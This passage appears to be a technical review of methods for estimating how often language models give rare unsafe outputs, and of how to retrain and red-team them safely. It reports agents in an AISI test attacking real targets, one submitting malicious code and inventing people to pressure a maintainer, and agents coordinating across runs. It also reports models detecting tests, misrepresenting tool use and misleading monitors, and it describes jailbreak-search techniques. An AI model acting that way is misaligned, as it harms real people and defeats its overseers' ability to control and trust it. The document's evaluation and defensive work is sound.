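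Those percentages make all three methods look better than they are. A count of 13 is uncertain by more than a quarter, and single runs varied widely. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the two most consistent versions of Weighted Ensemble, which is larger than the rate they were estimating. It was 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the other two methods, and would have been 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling with 14,336 draws. By this measure, Weighted Ensemble halved the number of samples needed, and the other two methods did worse than plain sampling. They were still more informative in one respect, since they returned zero in only 11% to 13% of runs, while plain sampling would have done so in 84%.

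Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs:

| Kind of request | 10,000 plain draws | Weighted Ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0% |

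Every method's estimates were low in the first two rows, as expected when a few large weights matter and most runs miss them. The events in these rows also aren't rare. With 1,024 plain draws, the standard deviations would have been 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble clearly improved on plain sampling only for illegal goods, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points compared with 0.16 for plain sampling.

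The table probably understates how well Angell and colleagues' method can work. The method depends on a proposal model that gives harmful responses more often than the target model, but in this rerun the proposal model responded harmfully to the disinformation request only 2.3% of the time, less often than the target model. Perhaps 1,024 samples were too few to both tune the proposal model and make the estimate.

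Weighted Ensemble can also give more accurate estimates than the other two methods when the evaluator changes the judge or its threshold after the run, as a human audit may require. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the errors of the other two methods rose to about 60%, while those of the Weighted Ensemble versions that used hidden states stayed within 3%. The other methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and generated too few of the milder ones that now counted as toxic.

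### Tilting the distribution gradually

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take their method from statistical physics. They choose a numerical score f(x) for responses and sample from a tilted version of the target model's distribution:

P_λ(x) = P(x) × exp(−λ f(x)) / Z(λ)

Here Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative λ favours high scores, and a positive λ favours low ones. No model samples from this distribution directly, so a Markov chain approximates it by repeatedly editing a response. At each step, the program cuts the current response at a random point and has the target model write a new ending. It always accepts the new version if the score moves in the direction λ favours, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−λ × change in score). At λ = −0.5, for example, it accepts a drop of two points 37% of the time.

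The program raises the tilt in stages, so that each stage starts from responses close to the ones it needs to sample. At the end, it pools the samples from all stages with some untilted samples and reweights them to recover the original distribution. Because the target model generated all the text, P cancels out of the weights, which depend only on the scores. In this form, the method doesn't need access to the model's internals or token probabilities, but the evaluator must be able to have the model continue a partial response.

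Dorman and colleagues applied it to a story model with eight million parameters, mainly with one prompt and completions of 100 tokens. Their two scores were a readability index, which is high for text that only older readers can follow, and the log-probability of the text. They did not study harm or use a safety judge. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the Markov chains reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did. In the far tails, some estimates changed by nearly their own size when the chains ran twice as long, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Chains with a strong tilt also tended to get stuck in text that kept repeating one syllable.

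This method would be much harder to apply to safety than to readability. A chain can move toward higher readability scores gradually because the index rises by degrees. Dorman and colleagues say that tilting doesn't work on a safe-or-unsafe verdict, which has no intermediate values, and they suggest a smoother substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. For a model that nearly always refuses, someone would first have to find a score that rises as outputs move from a refusal toward a harmful answer. The amount of computation would also matter, since at 400 million tokens per prompt, the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used would take about 125 billion tokens.

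### Testing an estimate with the finds from a search

An evaluator should begin with plain draws, which need no tuning and give a valid upper limit on the unsafe rate even if none of the responses are unsafe. If ten of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the estimate of 1% is typically off by about a third of its value, which is often accurate enough. The other estimators are worth the extra effort when the plain draws contain one unsafe response or none.

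The unsafe responses found by a diverse search don't give a rate, but they can help test the proposal model. The evaluator can compute P(x) and Q(x) for each unsafe response that PDPS has found without generating anything new. Suppose the harmful responses from the proposal model have weights around 0.0005, and one that PDPS found has a weight of 5. The proposal model almost never gives that response, so if the target model has many others like it, the estimate is too low no matter how often the evaluator repeats the run.

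## Estimating risk across many prompts and at the scale of use

A query risk describes a single wording, and people phrase the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without any attempt to trick the target model, and estimated the risk of each rewrite by importance sampling. Rewriting could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, as in these estimates for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes:

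| Model | Risk of the original | Risk of the riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The riskiest of 25 rewrites will usually be riskier than the original even if wording matters little, because the original is only one of 26 versions. But the gap was large, and it persisted in fresh responses from the target models. With 100 draws for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the riskiest rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. Some rewrites were milder than the original, which may explain part of the increase. One left out the user's admission that they wanted to trick a shop into a refund.

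A few risky wordings can account for most of the average risk. If Phi-4's users chose equally often among the 26 versions of the request in the table, and every version except the riskiest had the same risk as the original, the average risk would be about 0.19/26, or 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's risk.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

Suppose users send n prompts with query risks p₁ to pₙ and get one response to each. The expected number of unsafe responses is the sum of the risks. The chance of at least one is

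1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues multiply a million queries a day by a risk of 10⁻⁶ each, get one, and conclude that the model would on average produce at least one harmful output each day. The expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%. About 37% of days would have none, and 26% would have two or more. Multiplying approximates the chance well only when the result is far below one. For 10,000 such queries, both calculations give 1%. A 95% chance of at least one harmful output requires about three million queries.

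The expected number also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If one prompt in a million always fails and the others never do, the expected number is again one, but a failure is certain, and everyone who sends that prompt gets an unsafe response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates three quantities: the highest query risk among n prompts, the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response.

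### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to find out how often a model will fail in use is to test it on what users write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with each kind was their forecast of its rate after release, which they could later compare with the real rate.

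One response per conversation is enough for this purpose, because the average covers both the variety of prompts and the randomness of responses. But the average does not show the risk of any single query. Ten failures in a million conversations could come from ten prompts that always fail or from a million prompts that each fail once in 100,000 tries.

Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognize a test, and recognizing a test could change its behaviour. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all of the traditional tests.

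The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For misbehaviours involving disallowed content, it did so 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

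The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond again to prompts from its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service. Without these differences, changes in the prompts would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

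How rare a behaviour the method can measure depends on how many conversations it samples. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which would apply importance sampling to prompts, but they have not yet tested it.

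Outside evaluators don't have these conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Splitting can reach rarer events because it divides one small probability into several larger ones. It needs a severity score for responses and a defined probability distribution from which a program can draw prompts. It then works as follows:

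1. Draw a population of prompts at random, get a response to each and score it.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the population reaches, such as the top tenth, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the population with random variations of the survivors that also reach the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher levels until at least the fixed share of the population reaches the target severity.
5. Multiply the shares that passed at each stage.

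The multiplication is valid because a response that reaches the target has also reached every level below it:

P(target) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(target | last level)

Suppose the population is 100 prompts and the program keeps the best ten at each of three levels. After the third refill, 20 of the 100 prompts reach the target, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The run takes 370 responses, 100 at the start and 90 for each refill. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 56%, and plain sampling would need about 16,000 prompts to be as accurate. In practice the gain is smaller, because the new prompts resemble the survivors they came from.

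Step 3 distinguishes splitting from an evolutionary search. The program makes a small random change to a survivor and accepts it only if the new prompt passes two tests. First, the response to the new prompt must reach the current level. Second, the new prompt must pass a random draw, with a chance that depends on how probable it is under the original distribution compared with the old prompt. If the program rejects the change, it counts the old prompt again. Together these rules make the population a sample of the prompts that reach the level, in their original proportions. Rainbow Teaming and similar searches for coverage lack the second test, so their archives cannot be used to estimate how common the stored prompts are.

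Splitting, like the tilting method of Dorman and colleagues, needs a score that rises gradually towards the target. But such a score can mislead the search, as in the mazes of Lehman and Stanley. If a type of severe failure has no near neighbours with moderately high scores, the early levels may discard every prompt that could have led to it. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the result will show it.

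### RARETRAP, a test with random strings

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation, a form of splitting, to language models. Its system, RARETRAP, needs only the target model's responses.

The first problem was to define a distribution over prompts that a program can vary in small steps. RARETRAP draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. It then replaces each point with the nearest token to form a 40-token prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers usually changes only some of the tokens, and the normal distribution supplies the probabilities for the acceptance test.

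The resulting prompts are strings of characters from many scripts and contain no clear request. Eshra and colleagues measured two failures that waste computation: responses of at least 20,000 tokens, and extreme repetition, which they scored as one minus the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4.

The tests covered ten open models, each with two surrogates and both kinds of failure. RARETRAP reached the target in all 40 cases. In 16 of them it needed only 200 responses, but these failures were common enough for plain sampling to be sufficient, since at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused them. The other 24 cases took 1,900 to 3,700 responses. With the same surrogate for all ten models, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% in the sample for Phi-4-reasoning.

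They also tested two commercial models for overlong responses:

| Model and reasoning effort | Levels on the way (tokens) | Target (tokens) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 492, 1,022, 2,243 | 6,000 | 0.023% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 878, 1,719, 8,118 | 20,000 | 0.034% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 3,706 | 20,000 | 1.3% |

In the second row, a tenth of the population passed each of three levels, and 335 of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.034%. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% of those at the last stage, so the search was partly just finding prompts that passed the filter.

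Eshra and colleagues stress that these probabilities are not failure rates in real use, because few people send random strings. The estimates also depend heavily on which surrogate supplies the prompts, and switching surrogates changed the estimate for the same model and failure by a factor of up to about 60. Comparing models with the same surrogate is more informative, but a model that handles gibberish badly may still handle ordinary requests well.

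Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, and RARETRAP's estimates, averaged over five runs, agreed with those from plain sampling. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in those cases. Tied scores can also cause errors. If many responses are exactly as long as the threshold, more than a tenth of the population passes, but the program still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate is too low. In one additional run, two successive levels were both 275 tokens, so the second did not advance the search.

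RARETRAP did not measure harmful content. Measuring it would require a graded measure of harm and a distribution of meaningful prompts. A language model could rewrite the surviving prompts to produce readable ones, but the acceptance test would then have to account for the model's probability of making each rewrite and of reversing it.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

An evaluator who has a sample of realistic prompts but cannot vary them with known probabilities can only extrapolate. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the risk of each prompt in a small test set and use the largest values to forecast the risks in a much larger set.

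The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each query risk p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line:

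ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the highest risk among n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert ψ back to a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by a constant factor. If p is written as 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by that factor too. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. Then k has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third again at each step, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, which gives a highest risk of 0.2% and then 1.7%.

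The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test set. If one prompt in 1,000 had a risk above 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the same calculation for 100,000 prompts would give 0.03%, one-fiftieth of the original forecast. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it more stable, but all ten still come from one small sample.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used the risks of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, a step of at most a factor of 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some of the others must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. They also forecast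 the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 prompts, which for most settings was again at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set.

Most of these tests used a proxy for query risk. For each substance, Jones and colleagues chose one sentence containing harmful information and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

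They therefore also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts per substance and 100 or 500 sampled responses to each. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. However, the test counted any response containing a certain keyword as a failure, even if it was harmless. The error also had little room to be large, because with 100 responses the lowest measurable risk above zero is 1%, so a forecast and a measured risk can differ by at most two orders of magnitude.

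The largest observed risks are partly luck, as with the prompts that a search keeps, so the evaluator needs to sample fresh responses to the top prompts before fitting the line. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true risk of 1% and each gets 100 responses. About three will produce five or more unsafe responses by chance, so the highest observed risk will be at least 5%. A line through the top ten values would forecast still higher risks for a larger set, although every prompt's true risk is 1%.

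The forecasts are useful even when they are imprecise. Jones and colleagues considered an evaluator choosing between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast identified the option that found the higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

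Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in any of these tests. Jones and colleagues think this would work, but they have not tried it. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users, especially attackers, change what they write as they learn how a model responds.

### Predicting the risk of unseen rewrites

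Angell and colleagues made a similar prediction with direct estimates of query risk and no fitted curve. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 rewrites in a test set and treated the rest as future queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of test queries have a risk above 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds that level is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The predictions matched the held-out queries well at several thresholds.

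However, the held-out queries were new wordings of familiar requests. Each request had 25 rewrites and the split was random, so nearly every request had some in the test set and others among the "future" queries. Holding out whole requests would show whether the prediction also works for subjects the evaluator did not test.

Without a fitted curve, the method also cannot predict anything worse than the test set contains. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds a threshold, the formula gives a zero chance that any future query will exceed it. Even if the rewrites were independent, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed it, by the rule of three. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates of query risk with Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, which would replace the weakest part of each.

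### The cost of estimates that are too low or too high

When an estimate may be off by a factor of ten, the direction of the error matters. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built an early test bed where they could check estimates against measured probabilities. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion inputs per case, while each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

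Some of their methods searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them, as in importance sampling. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the model's internal activity for each input into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token. QLD did not need to find an actual input that produced it. The input searches did better overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

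Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before comparing them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an evaluator who knew the true probabilities would not need an estimate.

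Parulekar and Liu replace this loss with one that remains finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also apply splitting to the models' internal activity, with levels based on how close the chosen token comes to being the most likely one. This avoids searching for actual inputs, but the estimates depend on how well a fitted distribution describes that activity. Some estimates were far too low where the fit was poor, most visibly for hexadecimal strings.

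On the same test bed, the ranking of the methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When both were penalized about equally, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

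An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer QLD's bias, since a missed danger can do more damage than a delay. Someone dividing limited time among hundreds of possible failures loses more to false alarms and might prefer splitting. The direction of the error also matters when forecasting the highest risk among many prompts. The method of Jones and colleagues gave a figure that was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. That makes it the safer of the two, and its average error was also smaller.

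## Using the finds and limiting the risks of the search

A developer who has confirmed unsafe responses can train the model not to give them. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to refuse each prompt that caused a failure. This method suits prompt search because it uses the prompt and discards the unsafe response. A response search finds unusual responses to familiar prompts, so training benefits most from using those responses as examples of what to avoid.

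Reinforcement learning can do this. In GRPO, the method that Hajra and colleagues used, the model normally writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a judge or reward model scores them. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the responses score the same, the model learns nothing from them. At a query risk of 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no unsafe response, so ordinary training can rarely correct the failure. A developer could add an unsafe response found by a search to the group. If that response scores 0 and seven refusals score 1, the average is 0.875, and the unsafe response falls far below it.

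Training on varied examples should help because a model can unlearn one kind of failure and keep another. Suppose a model gives a common kind of unsafe response to a prompt 0.9% of the time and a rarer kind 0.1% of the time, for a query risk of 1%. If training removes only the common kind, the model still fails about once in a thousand tries.

### The PDPS retraining experiment

Hajra and colleagues tested whether more varied finds make better training data. They collected unsafe responses with PDPS, independent sampling and Diverse Beam Search, each returning 64 responses per prompt. They then trained a separate copy of one model on each collection for 25 passes, with the unsafe responses as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. Finally, they drew 64 independent responses per prompt from the original model and each copy:

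| Source of the unsafe examples | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75% |
| Diverse Beam Search | 41% |
| Independent sampling | 36% |
| PDPS | 24% |

The PDPS copy did better even though the test used independent sampling, which should, if anything, have favoured the copy trained on finds from independent sampling. The abstract describes the PDPS copy's advantage as 33% and 41% greater reductions in the success rate, but those percentages compare the rates that remained. The reductions were 51 percentage points for PDPS, 39 for independent sampling and 34 for Diverse Beam Search, so the PDPS reduction was 31% greater than that from independent sampling and 50% greater than that from Diverse Beam Search.

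The paper names neither the model nor the prompts. The starting rate of 75% doesn't identify the model, because it matches the rate from independent sampling in two of the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench and Llama 2 13B on MaliciousInstruct. Hajra and colleagues also don't report whether they tested on prompts kept out of training. If they didn't, the copies may have learned to refuse the training prompts and little else.

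They also do not report using the same number of examples from each method. In both of the matching experiments, PDPS found an unsafe response for at least 97% of prompts, and independent sampling found one for 75%. If the retraining used similar data, a quarter of the prompts had no example from independent sampling. PDPS may therefore have produced better results because it supplied more examples, whether or not they were more varied. The results for Diverse Beam Search fit this explanation on Llama but not on Qwen. On Qwen, it covered 88% of prompts, more than independent sampling, yet produced the worst training data. On Llama, it covered only 37%, and the ranking of the methods by coverage matches their ranking by results.

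The experiment also did not measure how often the copies refused harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would have a success rate of 0%. Mislabelled examples could push a model towards refusing harmless requests. At the 59% judge precision that Beyer and colleagues measured, about two in five of the "unsafe" examples would be safe answers that the model learns to avoid.

The 12-point difference between PDPS and independent sampling could be due to chance. Each method's figure comes from a single training run. If the test used 100 prompts, as the other experiments did, the difference has a 95% interval from about −1 to 25 points, treating the two tests as independent.

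Even the best copy was far from safe. Assuming every prompt has the same query risk, training on the PDPS finds cut that risk from about 2.1% to 0.43%. At that rate, the copy would fail on about 99% of prompts if 1,024 responses were sampled per prompt instead of 64. Real prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would be lower, but 64 responses per prompt are too few to tell how much lower.

### Whether the protection carries over to new attacks

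Retraining is more convincing if it also protects against attacks the model wasn't trained on. *CHASE* (2026) trains one model to rewrite harmful requests into attacks and another to resist them. A control experiment replaced the first model's attacks with ones from PAIR and kept the base model, training settings and evaluation the same. The model trained on PAIR's attacks resisted PAIR but did poorly against methods that work differently. It lowered attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the model trained on CHASE's own attacks.

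The researchers credit the attacks that their reinforcement learning found. But all of PAIR's attacks come from one family, so a varied set from another source might have worked as well. The experiment supports training on varied attacks, but it doesn't show which search should supply them.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses a design that could show this. It trains a model to answer every attack from one search method with a stock refusal, then tests the model with attacks from another method. The comparison includes Rainbow Teaming and uses 1,024 attacks from each method. It measures the share of attacks that still succeed and the number of distinct clusters among them. If training on method A's attacks protects against method B's, but not the reverse, then A's attacks cover more. Such a test also needs harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse too much.

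A collection of attacks can also go out of date. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker used to harden OpenAI's models. Many of the attacks it found against one model transferred poorly to others, because they used strategies specific to that model. Retraining also changes a model, so the developer needs to search again afterwards instead of only replaying old attacks. Hajra and colleagues similarly argue for searches that use little compute, because a developer can run them at many stages of training.

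These experiments concern attack prompts. Hajra and colleagues did not test whether training on rare responses to ordinary requests protects a model against attack prompts.

### When the success rate falls but the risk doesn't

If one judge labels the training examples, supplies the reward and runs the final test, the model can learn to write harmful text in a form that the judge misses. The measured attack success rate then falls more than the real one. A different judge and human readers should therefore check the results of the final test.

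PDPS can miss some kinds of unsafe response. Suppose a prompt has two kinds, each with a probability of 0.5%. One looks nothing like a refusal, and the other begins with several sentences of warnings. PDPS finds the first kind and prunes the second. After training has removed the first kind, PDPS finds nothing, although the query risk has only halved. Testing the trained model with the same search that supplied its training data therefore underestimates the remaining risk. Enough independent draws avoid this bias, and a different search method may find responses that PDPS missed.

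### The argument over misuse

Hajra and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to extract harmful answers from a released model. They defend publishing it by arguing that it creates no new weakness, because the model could already give these responses and an attacker can get them by raising the temperature or changing the prompt. They also argue that developers can use the finds to repair the model before release.

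This defence is strongest when an attacker wants a single answer, because they have no use for variety and can stop at the first success. At a query risk of 0.001, about 3,000 plain draws will probably be enough. Anyone with the model's weights can use an even easier method and force a non-refusing opening, as Qi and colleagues did. Developers gain more from variety because they have to fix every kind of failure and people have to read the finds.

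Critics can reply that whether most attacks are practical depends on how much computing and effort they take. Most people can't draw a million samples to find a response, but they can draw a thousand. A search that returns 16 varied responses also saves the attacker from sorting through a thousand.

This reply is stronger for models with open weights. A company that runs a closed model can notice a thousand requests for openings to the same prompt and block the account, but nobody can do that for a model on someone's own computer. PDPS needs hidden states, which anyone with the weights can read. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded, so retraining protects only later versions. The possible harm grows as open models improve. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models performed about as well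 on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Prompt search adds another risk, because prompts evolved on an open model can work on a closed one. The attacker doesn't need an unrestricted model to write them. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) started with a safety-trained model and trained it to write effective attacks, including for goals that did not appear in training and were given only as plain descriptions. Defenders and attackers both want this ability because it lets them quickly test for a newly imagined harm.

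Success rates can't settle the dispute, since a judge may count a response as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. In a better experiment, several teams with the same hardware and time would use plain sampling, forced openings or PDPS, and experts would judge which answers would help someone do harm. For the models tested so far, PDPS probably adds little for an attacker who has the weights, because forcing an opening is simpler. That could change as developers train models to recover from bad openings, since searching for rare responses would then be one of the remaining ways to get harmful answers.

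The finds are more dangerous than the method, because an archive of tested prompts and complete answers is ready to use, while someone who reads about PDPS still has to run it and check the results.

### Archives and the people who read them

A search such as RainbowPlus can leave thousands of successful prompts in its archive. An evaluator can make the archive less dangerous by encrypting it, storing prompts separately from responses, recording who opens it and setting a date for deletion. For an open model, the prompt, settings and random seed may be enough to regenerate a response, so they need the same protection as the response itself.

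For the most dangerous subjects, such as weapons, the evaluator may not need complete answers. The program can stop each response once the model has clearly begun to comply, and a specialist can judge the fragment. This sacrifices some accuracy, because the full response might have been useless or ended in a refusal. Some material, such as sexual content about children, may be illegal to create or possess even for a test, so the evaluator should exclude it before the search starts.

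The search method also changes what human labellers read. For 400 prompts, PDPS can return 6,400 responses, while drawing 1,024 per prompt gives 409,600. But a larger share of the smaller set will be harmful, and the harms will be more varied. Removing false alarms with a second judge raises the harmful share further. An hour of reading may therefore be more distressing than an hour spent on a random sample, and limiting hours alone may not protect labellers. The evaluator can also limit the number of harmful responses per shift, tell labellers beforehand what they will see, let them decline whole subjects without penalty, and pay for counselling.

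### When an output is an action

An agent can do damage as soon as a program carries out its output, whereas harmful text does most of its damage when someone acts on it. A population-based search over an agent's behaviour might carry out hundreds of actions, and selecting for diversity would favour the unusual ones.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows the danger, although the test was not a diversity search. AISI had seven models attack two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs, to compare the networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted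 malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Most runs went as intended. If ten in 122 runs include unsanctioned actions, a pilot of ten independent runs would have a 43% chance of showing none, while about 84 of 1,024 runs would include them. However, the real runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Keeping runs apart is therefore necessary both for safety and for a valid estimate of the rate.

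The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through the Tor anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. Some task prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

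*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the same failure without connecting to the internet. The researchers restarted from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the result of every tool call. With about four edits, Mythos 5 mostly acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

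As in response search, the researchers held the situation fixed and sampled several continuations. With only one sample, they would probably have concluded that the instruction worked. The instruction failed in three samples, which also shows why an evaluator can't rely on instructions to contain an agent.

A drawback of a closed environment is that the model may recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that the later Opus 5.5 attacked less partly because it more often considered that it might be in a test. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They argue that bad behaviour still counts even if the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated, because Mythos 5 described real people that way during the incident. Such reasoning can also mislead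 a monitor, so a judge should assess an agent's actions separately from its stated reasons.

Evaluators also have to check that a closed environment is closed. Anthropic found four other incidents in tests built by one of its evaluation partners. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Before each series of runs, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

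### Safeguards in proportion to the danger

A search that produces rude text doesn't need the precautions of one that produces cyberattacks. These are reasonable minimum levels:

| What the search may produce | Main danger | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive text or advice on minor offences | Distress to readers, leaked prompts | Restricted archive, limits on reading |
| Instructions that could help someone cause serious harm | Theft or publication of usable answers | Shortened responses, specialist readers, no copies outside a secure store |
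| Actions by an agent | Immediate effects on real people and systems | No route to real systems, live monitoring, a tested way to stop every run |

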